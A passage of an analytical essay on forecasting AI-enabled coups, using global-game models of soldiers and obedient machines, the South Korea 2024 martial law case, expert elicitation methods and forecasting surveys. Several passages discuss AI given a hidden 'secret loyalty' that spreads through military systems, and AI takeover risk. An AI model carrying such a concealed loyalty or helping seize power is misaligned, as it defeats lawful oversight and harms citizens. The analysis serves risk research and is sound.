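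Beth Rabinowitz, the political scientist who wrote the Strategy Bridge review, finds other cases less convincing. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages and confused senior officers, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk in 2016 and also failed. The Turkish case may be weaker evidence against Singh than it seems, because President Erdoğan spoke to the country by video call on CNN Türk before soldiers reached its studios.

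Rabinowitz also suggests that plotters' messages may convince soldiers only if the soldiers already see the government as illegitimate. Expectations are easy to infer after a coup, when the winner is known, but a forecaster has to estimate them beforehand.

Machines would change this contest because they would not try to join the winning side. A false claim of victory on the radio would have no effect on machines that obeyed only lawful orders, and a president could not win back machines that obeyed the plotters by appealing to the troops.

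### Counting the people who can refuse

Another approach is to count the people whose refusal could stop an attempt. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He developed the idea to explain why some governments find it harder than others to change policy, but it also applies to coups. A general whose troops guard the capital may be a veto player, and the officials who run the payments system may be too.

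Suppose a coup needs 20 people, and each agrees with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI did the work of 17 of them, the chance that the other three all agreed would be 0.8³, or about 51%. In this example, the reduced need for accomplices that concerns Forethought makes it about 44 times as likely that everyone needed agrees.

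But people in a plot don't decide independently. Officers in the same army share grievances and hear the same rumours, plotters approach the people they think most likely to agree, and each recruit is more willing if others have already joined. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the officers are so discontented that each agrees with probability 0.98, and that otherwise each agrees with probability 0.26. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all 20 agree is now 50%. If automation cut the number needed to three, the chance of full agreement would rise to 71%, an increase of less than half. Similarly, in Tsebelis's theory, a veto player who always wants the same thing as another adds no obstacle.

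The calculation also assumes that nobody is replaceable. If any 15 of the 20 would be enough, the chance of getting them is 80%, even if they decide independently. And people who could stop a seizure of power don't always try. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) is about dictators' allies who could resist a power grab but put up little resistance.

### A model with a threshold

A model can combine Singh's idea with the counting approach by making each soldier's choice depend on what the others are likely to do. In the model, each soldier in a large army chooses whether to join a coup. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of the army needed to overthrow it. A soldier who joins loses c, but gains a prize of 1 if the coup succeeds. A soldier who stays out gains and loses nothing. A soldier should therefore join if the chance of success is greater than c.

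If everybody knew θ exactly, the model often couldn't predict what would happen. Suppose θ is 0.3 and c is 0.6. Two outcomes are then stable. If soldiers expect everyone to join, each gains 0.4 by joining, so they all join. If they expect nobody to join, each would lose 0.6 by joining, so they all stay out.

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little private uncertainty can remove this ambiguity. Models that use their method are called global games. Suppose each soldier has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ and joins if that estimate is below some cutoff. The reasoning then goes as follows:

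1. Consider a soldier whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff. He must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so he must think the chance of success is exactly c.
2. Everyone with a lower estimate will join. He can't tell whether his own estimate is higher or lower than most, so he regards every possible share of joiners, from 0 to 1, as equally likely.
3. Because the estimates are nearly exact, the regime's true strength must be very close to the cutoff, which we can call θ\*. The coup succeeds if the share of joiners is at least θ\*, and the chance of that is 1 − θ\*.
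4. Setting 1 − θ\* equal to c gives

θ\* = 1 − c

If c is 0.6, a coup succeeds against any regime with a strength of 0.4 or less, and fails against any stronger regime because soldiers don't join. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, derive an equivalent threshold of r/(1 + r), where a soldier who joins gains r if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Here a soldier gains 1 − c or loses c, so r is the ratio (1 − c)/c and the threshold is again 1 − c.

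### Adding machines

Now suppose that machines make up part of the force. The plotters control a share a, and a share b never joins. The other 1 − a − b are soldiers who choose as before. A soldier at the cutoff still regards every share of *those soldiers* joining as equally likely, so the chance that the total reaches θ\* is

1 − (θ\* − a)/(1 − a − b)

Setting this equal to c and rearranging gives

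θ\* = a + (1 − a − b)(1 − c)

With c at 0.6, the threshold is 0.4 if there are no machines. It rises to 0.7 if half of the force is machines that obey the plotters, and falls to 0.2 if that half is machines that refuse. The threshold is a weighted average in which obedient machines count as 1, machines that refuse count as 0, and soldiers count as 1 − c. Automation therefore makes a coup easier if the share of machines that obey the plotters is greater than 1 − c, which is 40% here.

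Obedient machines also affect the soldiers' choices. If machines that obey the plotters make up half of the force, they can overthrow any regime of strength up to 0.5 without help. The model's threshold is higher, at 0.7, because soldiers are more willing to join when they see that the plotters already have half of the force.

A threshold isn't a probability. To get one, the forecaster also needs to know how strong regimes are likely to be. This table shows two possibilities, again with c at 0.6:

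| Machines | θ\* | Chance of success if every strength from 0 to 1 is equally likely | Chance if strength averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 40% | 0.003% |
| Half obey the plotters | 0.70 | 70% | 16% |
| Half never join | 0.20 | 20% | About one in a billion |
| A quarter obey, a quarter never join | 0.45 | 45% | 0.02% |

Giving the plotters control of half of the force less than doubles their chance of success in one column and multiplies it by about 5,000 in the other. The second column is probably closer to an established democracy, where most regimes would be much stronger than the threshold, but the exact numbers are invented.

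### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every unit of force counts equally, that everybody chooses once and at the same time, and that soldiers who stay out face no punishment if the coup succeeds. It also assumes that the machines always behave as expected and that the soldiers know how many machines the plotters control. The model can't represent an officer who waits a few hours before choosing, although computer simulations of many agents can.

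The model also holds the regime's strength constant as the army automates, which may be its most misleading assumption. In Davidson's example, 10% of the force is loyal and 90% does nothing. Setting a to 0.1 and b to 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.1, so automation seems to have made coups much harder. But if the 90% would not defend the government either, the regime's strength might fall below 0.1, and the coup would succeed. To judge whether machines that never join a coup are a safeguard, a forecaster also needs to know whether they would resist one.

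In reality, soldiers may not know what the plotters control. The closest published parallel is a model of attacks on a currency. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds one large investor to a global game with many small ones. George Soros was thought to have played that role in the 1992 attack on the British pound. With the large investor present, the small ones were willing to attack a currency with stronger fundamentals than they otherwise would, but the difference could be small or even zero, depending on how precise each side's information was. The large investor had much more influence if it could signal to the others first. Similarly, plotters whose machines seized the capital in full view would probably attract more soldiers than plotters who kept their machines secret.

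The simplest version of the model also leaves out the broadcasts that Singh emphasizes, because soldiers rely only on private estimates. When those estimates are inaccurate, soldiers rely more on shared beliefs about the regime. Baker and colleagues give an equation for this case. If c is 0.6 and the errors in private estimates vary as much as regime strength does, the threshold is about 0.59 when soldiers generally expect a regime strength of 0 and about 0.10 when they expect 1. A broadcast that changed those expectations could therefore have a larger effect than automating half the army does in the simple model.

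### South Korea, December 2024

South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law shows how people can stop a seizure of power without openly refusing to take part. He declared martial law on television on the night of 3 December 2024, after a standoff with the opposition-controlled legislature. He had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, but several testified that he simply informed them of his decision. Heavily armed soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to overturn the decree, which forced the cabinet to lift it within hours, according to WFTV's *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*.

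Some people refused to carry out instructions, and others delayed them. A deputy director of the intelligence service testified that Yoon had called him and that he did not act on instructions to help arrest politicians. Staff at the command that defends the capital held up clearance for helicopters carrying special forces to the legislature, and a colonel from the same command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way there. The delays mattered because lawmakers needed only about two and a half hours to assemble and vote. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said lawmakers had been able to vote partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

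The court also found that Yoon had broken the law by mobilizing the armed forces and police to stop parliament from using its powers, Newsbeast's *Οριστική καθαίρεση του προέδρου Γιουν στη Νότια Κορέα από το Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* reported. But his security service did obey him, blocking investigators with barricades when they tried to arrest him at his residence in January 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. A second attempt succeeded later that month, when the guards put up little resistance.

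In February 2026, Yoon received a life sentence for leading an insurrection, and he has appealed. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he is also appealing a 30-year term for allegedly ordering drone flights to raise tensions with North Korea and justify martial law. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included obstructing his arrest.

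The courts have had more trouble with Han Duck-soo, who was prime minister at the time. He testified that he tried to dissuade Yoon, but prosecutors said he called a cabinet meeting to make the decree look legitimate. A court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, and an appeals court reduced this to 15. In November 2026, the Supreme Court sent the case back because it found too little proof of his intent, though it upheld his conviction for other acts, including examining plans to cut off power and water to certain media outlets (News, *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence*, 2026). Even after two years of investigation, it is hard to say whether Han should count as having joined or refused.

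The model fits part of this story. Many soldiers probably thought that the decree might fail and that obeying it could ruin them. The long prison sentences may raise c for anyone asked to join a future attempt. If c rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the threshold for an army of people would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. But if machines that obeyed the plotters made up half of the force, it would fall only from 0.7 to 0.6, because the threat of prison doesn't deter machines.

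Automation might also have removed the delays. Machines that obeyed the president would presumably have kept the lawmakers out. Machines that obeyed the law would have had to decide that night whether the decree was legal, a question the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on. Machines told to do nothing in such a dispute would have let the lawmakers through but not protected them from any troops who obeyed the president.

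### Fitting the model to past coups

Baker and colleagues fitted a global game to the Cline Center's data for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Their model has one equation for how much people would gain from a successful coup and another for how strong the regime is. In the model, an attempt occurs when the expected gain is positive, and it succeeds if the regime's strength is below a threshold.

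The results for the first equation are sensible, in that coups appear less attractive in countries that are richer, growing faster, more democratic or more politically stable. Baker and colleagues estimated regime strength much less precisely, because only country-years with a coup attempt provide information about it. Of these 839 country-years, only 398 had complete data for all the predictors in their preferred version.

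Counterintuitively, governments that had taken more steps to protect themselves from coups appeared to be weaker. In a simulation, increasing these protections by one standard deviation raised the number of successful coups by about 16%. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments in danger are more likely to adopt protections, so the protections may be a sign of weakness rather than a cause. This would be a serious problem for a forecast about AI. If vulnerable governments were the first to adopt rules against loyal machines, a fitted model could make the rules look harmful.

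The model's measure of participation also has problems. Coup datasets don't record what share of an army joined, so Baker and colleagues treated conspiracies as attempts that fewer than 10% joined and popular coups as attempts that more than 90% joined. All 198 conspiracies failed, and 71 of the 82 popular coups succeeded. This is weaker evidence that participation matters than it looks, because the paper's failures probably include plots stopped before anyone acted, which failed by definition. The Cline Center's conspiracies are plots of this kind, and the paper counts 463 country-years with a failed coup, more than the 408 failed attempts on the Cline Center's latest list.

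The estimates don't support the assumption of nearly exact information, either. In the version that estimates the error in soldiers' private information, that error is at least as large as the normal variation in regime strength. The simple formula for θ\* is therefore useful for understanding the problem, but it probably doesn't describe how soldiers have chosen sides. Laboratory experiments also give only limited support to global games. Baker and colleagues cite one study in which a model of people who think only a few steps ahead often explained the results better.

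Baker and colleagues use their model to explore how history might have been different, but they do not use it to forecast coups in years left out of the fitting. Until someone does, there is no evidence that a model of soldiers' choices forecasts ordinary coups better than a random forest does.

### Would AI lead to more attempts or more successes?

In Baker and colleagues' model, the number of coup attempts depends only on the expected gain, so a weaker regime doesn't attract more of them. If AI made governments easier to overthrow, the model would predict the same number of attempts but more successes.

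*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that plotters choose when to act and do so as soon as their chances are good enough to justify the risk. The share of coups that succeed therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, not how strong governments are. This would explain why about half of all attempts succeed, and why that share has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer. By this logic, AI would lead to more attempts, and about half of them would still succeed.

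Capozza's account fits the historical pattern better, but it implies that plotters' chances can improve greatly without any change in the coup data. Suppose plotters will act only if they have at least a 50% chance of success, and AI gradually raises their chances from 5% to 45%. Nobody attempts a coup, but a small further improvement would be enough to start one. Capozza also questions whether it makes sense to count a share of the army at all. In his model, weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power determine who matters, and extra numbers add nothing. A few machines guarding the president's office could then matter more than thousands on the border.

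### Rival forces

Rulers have long tried to prevent coups by dividing their armed forces into rivals that watch each other, a strategy called counterbalancing. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, who has studied it in many countries, found that it makes coups more likely to fail. But she found that creating a new rival force makes an attempt more likely in the following year, since officers may act before they lose influence. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also treats military retaliation as a significant risk for dictators who divide their forces, and stresses that timing is important.

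The model suggests that dividing control of the machines could help a great deal. If plotters control machines that make up half of the force, the threshold is 0.7. If they control only half of those machines and the other half never join, it is 0.45, close to the 0.4 for an army without machines. But if the same company supplied both halves and had given them a hidden loyalty, control would not really be divided.

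Counterbalancing also makes past data harder to interpret. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) pointed out that neither Syria nor France had had a successful coup for more than thirty years. They argued that France had little underlying risk, while Syria had a high risk that its rulers contained with patronage, rival forces and ethnic favouritism in the army. A forecaster who only counted recent coups would have treated the two countries alike. Similarly, a country with automated forces and no coups could have little underlying risk, or a high risk that its rulers are containing.

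Rival forces are designed to protect a leader from the army, so they are less useful against a leader who wants to seize more power. Yoon's security service protected him from investigators who had a court warrant. If a president controls the army, the police and the guard, dividing machines among them does little to restrain him unless somebody else can also give them orders.

### What a forecaster could measure

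Researchers could observe some of the model's inputs. Governments know how much of their force is automated and who has the authority to command it, and outsiders could estimate some of this from procurement records and laws. Engineers could test whether the machines refuse illegal orders, although such a test might miss a secret loyalty. The punishment for joining a failed coup is usually public.

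Forecasters would have to guess how strong the regime is, what soldiers actually expect and how they weigh the risks of joining. If c could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, the threshold would be between 0.2 and 0.6 without machines, and between 0.6 and 0.8 if machines that obey the plotters made up half of the force. Obedient machines raise the threshold for any given c, so forecasters can be more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size.

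How often someone will attempt a coup is even harder to estimate. Anderson quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak, who doubted that anybody could scientifically explain the ambitions of a few well-placed individuals. One option is to use the historical rate, which is about 0.075% a year for old, rich democracies, based on a single attempt in France in 1961. Multiplying this rate by the chances of success in the table gives two very different forecasts of what happens if plotters are given half of the force. If all regime strengths are equally likely, the risk of a successful coup rises from 0.03% to 0.05% a year. If regimes are usually strong, it rises from about 0.000002% to 0.012% a year. Both forecasts assume that better odds would not lead more people to try, an assumption Capozza rejects.

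## Can experts give a probability worth using?

Forecasters who use models of soldiers' choices still have to guess how strong a regime is and how many people would try to overthrow it if their chances improved. They could ask people who study coups, armies or AI. These experts can consider things that no dataset records, such as how far one company's AI has spread through a defence ministry. But very few of them have published a probability for an AI-enabled coup.

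### Davidson's 10%

The best-known estimate is Davidson's rough 10% for the United States, which he gave to Filan in August 2025 and called "very made up". He thinks the risk of AI itself taking over is about the same.

He considered several steps towards a coup fairly likely. A very small number of companies would develop superintelligent AI, and either the government would take control of it or the companies' chief executives would keep it, with few effective checks on them. He also expected those executives to want somewhat more power. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who he said was already changing the instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views Musk liked.

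Davidson was less sure about two other steps. An executive would have to do something outrageous, such as giving an AI a secret loyalty, before the world had put checks in place. The plan would then have to work, with the loyalty spreading through a complicated set of military systems. He suggested 40% for each step, or 16% for both, and the likely steps would bring that down to around 10%. Three likely steps at 85% each, for example, would make the total just under 10%.

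While explaining this, he wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a head of state might also seize power and perhaps the two routes should be added. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a combined chance of 19%. His two uncertain steps mostly describe a plot by a company, and he offered no similar breakdown for a head of state.

Davidson didn't give Filan a period for the 10%, but he had given one the previous month in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed about 10% over the next 30 years, and about 2% if existing political trends continued and AI played no part. Treisman's historical hazard of 1 in 2,500 a year adds up to 1.2% over 30 years, which is close to Davidson's 2%. Davidson therefore differs from the historical record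 almost entirely because of AI, which he thinks makes the risk about five times as high.

A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. But Davidson expects a dangerous period, followed by a much safer one if AI systems throughout the government and army end up protecting the balance of power. If all the risk fell within one decade, it would be about 1% a year during that decade and close to zero afterwards. He declined to give a number for the next five years, though he thought a coup in that time was possible if AI automated AI research within about three years.

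### What other people have estimated

Other surveys and forecasting platforms have asked about related events, but the events differ so much that the numbers can't simply be averaged.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to covering AI and democracy together. The institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting competitions. In May and June 2026, it asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040, by the Economist Intelligence Unit's definition. China and Russia already are, and the median expert expected little change. But if AI progress was rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight, including the United States, would become authoritarian. "Rapid" meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the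 best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to the scenario Forethought considers.

This is a high estimate. A 25% chance of losing two democracies out of eight means an average risk for each of at least 6% by 2040, or about 0.45% a year. That is about eleven times Treisman's estimate for the United States. However, the eight include India, which fell below one of his thresholds in 2019, so the risk for the United States alone could be lower. The question also covers gradual erosion, in which AI might play only a small part.

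Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to prevent it. The survey defined this risk as AI concentrating power and resources in ways that increase inequality, and either $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy would count as catastrophic. An expert could therefore give a high probability while thinking only about the profits of large companies, so these figures can't be read as the probability of a coup.

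Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists. On average, they gave an 8% chance that by 2032 the United States would best fit the description of a system whose leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks. They gave a 27% chance that it would best fit one with unfair elections and weak checks. The question didn't mention AI, but an AI-enabled coup would probably lead to the worse of the two.

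Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people enter probabilities without betting money. By January 2025, 66 forecasters had answered its question *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy*. They gave an 82.4% chance that the US would remain one until 2030 and a 60% chance that it would do so until 2050. Another Metaculus question, *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), has an estimate of 52.5% for 2040. It links to a question about how much democracy there will be five years after AGI, which has an estimate of 13.2%. If both questions measure the share of people living in democracies, these forecasters expect AGI to be disastrous for democracy, but only 29 people answered one and 36 the other.

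| Source and date | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | About 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm worldwide from AI-driven concentration of power | To 2030 | 18% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Two of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | By 2040 | About 25% (median) |
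| Bright Line Watch, July 2026 | US leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks | In 2032 | 8% (mean) |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | US ceases to be a liberal democracy | By 2030 | 17.6% |

Even if both groups had answered the same question, the results would depend on how their answers were combined. Suppose five experts give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their median is 1%, but their mean is about 12%, mostly because of the 50% answer. Some researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 2%. Comparing the political scientists' mean with the AI experts' median could therefore be misleading.

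### Asking experts systematically

Davidson's estimate was one person's answer in a conversation. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure for collecting, checking and combining experts' probabilities, so that the result depends less on who speaks first or most confidently.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses repeated anonymous questionnaires. In Saeri and colleagues' version, which had three rounds, experts gave ratings and reasons, read each other's responses, and could then change their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The rounds also reveal when experts disagree only because they understood a question differently. But the panel may still converge because people dislike being outliers, so agreement after the last round isn't proof that the experts are right.

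The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), developed by Mark Burgman and colleagues in Australia, puts more emphasis on discussion. To estimate a probability, each expert privately gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, so that they think about the extremes before settling on a number. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion in which experts share evidence and explain why they differ. They don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically.

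Roger Cooke's "classical model" also tests the experts. Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, asks them for the quantities of interest and for a set of other quantities whose true values he knows but they don't. For each quantity, the expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest of these numbers, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above the highest. Cooke measures the difference between these shares, p, and the shares that actually occurred, s, with

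I = Σ s × ln(s / p)

He then calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. This probability is the calibration score. With ten test questions, an expert whose ranges contain all the true values, five below the medians and five above, scores about 0.55. If four true values fall outside the ranges, two below and two above, the score is about 0.10. If six fall outside, three below and three above, it is about 0.002. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so if all three experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would count about 300 times as much as the third.

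In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 studies that had used this method, setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking the results on the rest. The weighted panels did better than simple averages in 26 studies on a measure that combined calibration with how narrow the ranges were. Simple averages were better calibrated. Weighting therefore made the answers more precise but somewhat less reliable, which is an uncomfortable trade-off when estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe.

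### A panel on AI-enabled coups

The panel would need to forecast an event that a referee could recognize. The question could be whether, by the end of 2040, a group of fewer than fifty people will have taken or kept control of the US government in defiance of an election result or a final court ruling, using AI for work that soldiers, police or officials would otherwise have had to do. People could still disagree about who would have been needed without AI. South Korean courts spent more than a year arguing about one prime minister's role in the martial law decree, so the panel should name the referee in advance.

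Small details in a question's wording also matter. In one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

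No one is an expert on every part of this event. Coup scholars know why soldiers join plots but may know little about testing AI for hidden loyalties, and AI researchers may never have met an army officer. A panel could ask each group about its own field and test it there:

| Group | What to ask them about | Possible test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars of coups and democratic breakdown | How often leaders or officers would attempt a seizure if they expected little resistance | Past success rates for attempts by different ranks, and the number of attempts worldwide next year |
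| Serving and retired officers, military lawyers | Who could command automated forces, and whether others would stop them | How long past mobilizations took, and how often audits found that units had broken command rules |
| AI researchers and security testers | Whether a hidden loyalty would survive testing and spread to other systems | How many planted backdoors a test team finds, and how well new models perform on unpublished tasks |
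| Officials who buy weapons and software | How quickly armies will automate, and from how many suppliers | Delivery dates and quantities for past programmes |

The panel should include sceptics such as Steckler and Gunitsky, because a panel made up only of people already worried about AI-enabled coups would be hard to trust. AI company employees know the most about unreleased models but have a stake in the answer, so it might be better to ask them for evidence than for the final probabilities.

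Cooke's method works best for quantities, so the panel could estimate, for example, what share of an army's autonomous units one person will be able to command in 2035. Turning such answers into the probability of a coup requires combining estimates for a series of linked steps. The test questions also have a serious limitation, because an officer who knows exactly how long past mobilizations took might be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a general would stop a president's robots, which nobody has seen happen.

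### How accurate have experts been?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. He also found that specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. Events that the experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory.

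Tetlock later helped run a project in a forecasting competition sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. It found that some people forecast much better than others year after year, and he called the best superforecasters. But most questions in that competition had answers within about a year. Tetlock has written that in his earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away, and Davidson's estimate covers thirty years.

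In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of various catastrophes by 2100. Over several months, they tried to persuade each other and could revise their answers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. The debate did little to close the gap. A panel on AI-enabled coups might end the same way, with the two groups' estimates about a factor of ten apart.

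The institute checked some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by then, and experts about 9%. Across all the questions with known answers, neither group was clearly more accurate. Participants' accuracy on these questions was also not clearly related to how worried they were about the long term, so we can't tell from these results which group to believe about extinction.

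These errors suggest that an expert panel might expect armies to automate later than they will. They are less informative about how people would react to automation, a subject on which political scientists have sometimes erred in the other direction by overestimating the danger. Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts of particular events because they have tended to be too pessimistic. The experts' politics might contribute to this pessimism. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* reports that the political scientists from whom Bright Line Watch recruits include 8.5 Democrats for every Republican, though it doesn't treat partisanship as a major explanation.

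Metaculus forecasters gave the United States a 17.6% chance of ceasing to be a liberal democracy by 2030, and V-Dem's ratings for 2025 no longer counted it as one. This doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, because events with a 17.6% probability should happen about one time in six.

*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026) argues that long-term markets are unreliable because traders can earn more interest elsewhere while they wait for a result. It cites a study of 1,787 betting markets, in which prices were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points when more than 100 days remained, an error larger than a 3% risk itself. But the study found that unlikely events were overpriced, so markets would tend to exaggerate the danger of a coup, whereas the article claims that they underestimate democratic decline. As one reader pointed out, the argument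 about interest also doesn't apply to Metaculus, where forecasters don't have to stake money.

### Can anyone be calibrated about a single catastrophe?

Nobody can check calibration from a single forecast. Whether or not the United States has an AI-enabled coup in the next thirty years, the outcome would not show that 10% was the right probability.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a coup within thirty years and another gives 1%. Thirty years without a coup would favour the second forecaster by only 99 to 90, so someone who trusted them equally at the start would then be 52% confident in the second. It would take about thirty countries with independent risks, each going thirty years without a coup, to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. A single coup would favour the first by 10 to 1, but by then the forecast would have lost its main purpose.

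This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a government deciding whether to limit one person's control of automated weapons still has to act on some view of the risk. It can at least prefer forecasters whose reasoning passes the available tests.

One such test is to ask conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the median answer for 2100 was 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Researchers will find out which scenario is closer to the truth long before 2100. They can also check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. Someone who gives a 25% chance of two democracies falling if progress is rapid, and thinks rapid progress 40% likely, must give at least a 10% chance of two democracies falling overall. Consistent answers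 can still be inaccurate, though, and they may not isolate the effect of AI. Rapid progress might coincide with an arms race between great powers that would endanger democracy anyway.

Forecasters can also predict events in the next few years that would make a coup more or less likely. Metaculus and Bright Line Watch do this for American democracy with an index that combines 153 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. On one question, forecasters gave a 3.5% chance that a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. Of the 37 possible events that the index tracks for 2025–2026, 11 had happened by July 2026, so the forecasters are already building a track record. The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) announced $10,000 in prizes, including $2,500 for forecasts collected when Bright Line Watch surveyed its experts, so that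 the forecasters could be compared with the experts.

Davidson suggested warning signs of AI-enabled coups in particular, including the gap between the leading company's AI and its rivals', the extent of military automation, and whether Congress or the courts can see how companies and the president use dangerous capabilities. A forecaster might predict when an army will first let an autonomous unit use force without a person's approval, or how many suppliers will have built its systems by 2030. But somebody has to choose the signs, and one critic of the Threat Index complained that left-wing academics had just listed things they thought the current administration might do. And a forecaster who predicts each sign correctly could still be wrong about how much it raises the risk of a coup. The persuasion tournament is discouraging here, because good short-term forecasters disagreed about the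 long-term risk.

Researchers can also score forecasters against each other. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and others proposed in 2021, two groups answer the same question separately, and each person is rewarded for predicting the other group's median. If forecasters believe the other group is well informed and trying to be accurate, their best strategy is to work out the true probability. On questions with known answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes. Metaculus users make a similar forecast when they predict how Bright Line Watch's experts will rate American democracy at the end of 2026. They expected a rating of 51 out of 100, well below the 60 the experts gave in July.

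Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, however, so it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If each group knows that Davidson said 10%, the easiest way to predict the other group's answer is to start from 10%. A panel could reduce this problem by collecting first estimates before showing anyone a published figure, and by recruiting people who haven't read Forethought's report. It still couldn't detect an assumption that coup scholars, officers and AI researchers all shared.

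## Can weighted scenarios produce a forecast?

Experts might estimate how likely each step towards an AI-enabled coup is, but somebody still has to combine their estimates into one probability. Risk analysts often do this with weighted scenarios. They describe several ways the event could happen, estimate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities.

Many scenario planners object to assigning probabilities to scenarios. Companies use scenarios to prepare for several possible futures without having to decide which is most likely. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett 2014), the first planners at the oil company Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN insisted that nobody should ever assign them. Millett thinks the question is still open. A forecaster needs probabilities, though a government that only wants to test its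 laws against an attempted coup may not.

### Multiplying along a route

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two techniques from high-risk industries. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts with an initial event and follows its possible consequences. For an AI-enabled coup, an event tree might start when an army widely deploys autonomous weapons, then branch according to who can command them and whether that person tries to misuse them.

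Each branch gets a probability that assumes everything earlier on the path has happened. The forecaster multiplies the probabilities along every path that ends in a seizure of power, then adds the results. Adding is safe because any two paths separate at some branch, so they can't both happen. For three events, with the vertical bar meaning "given", the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

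Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster considers three events that could happen in one country by 2040:

- **Dominant project (30%):** one AI project gets far ahead of all its rivals.
- **Concentrated control (25%):** one person or a small group gains sole control of the country's automated forces.
- **Failed oversight (40%):** courts, legislators and auditors fail to restrain whoever controls the technology.

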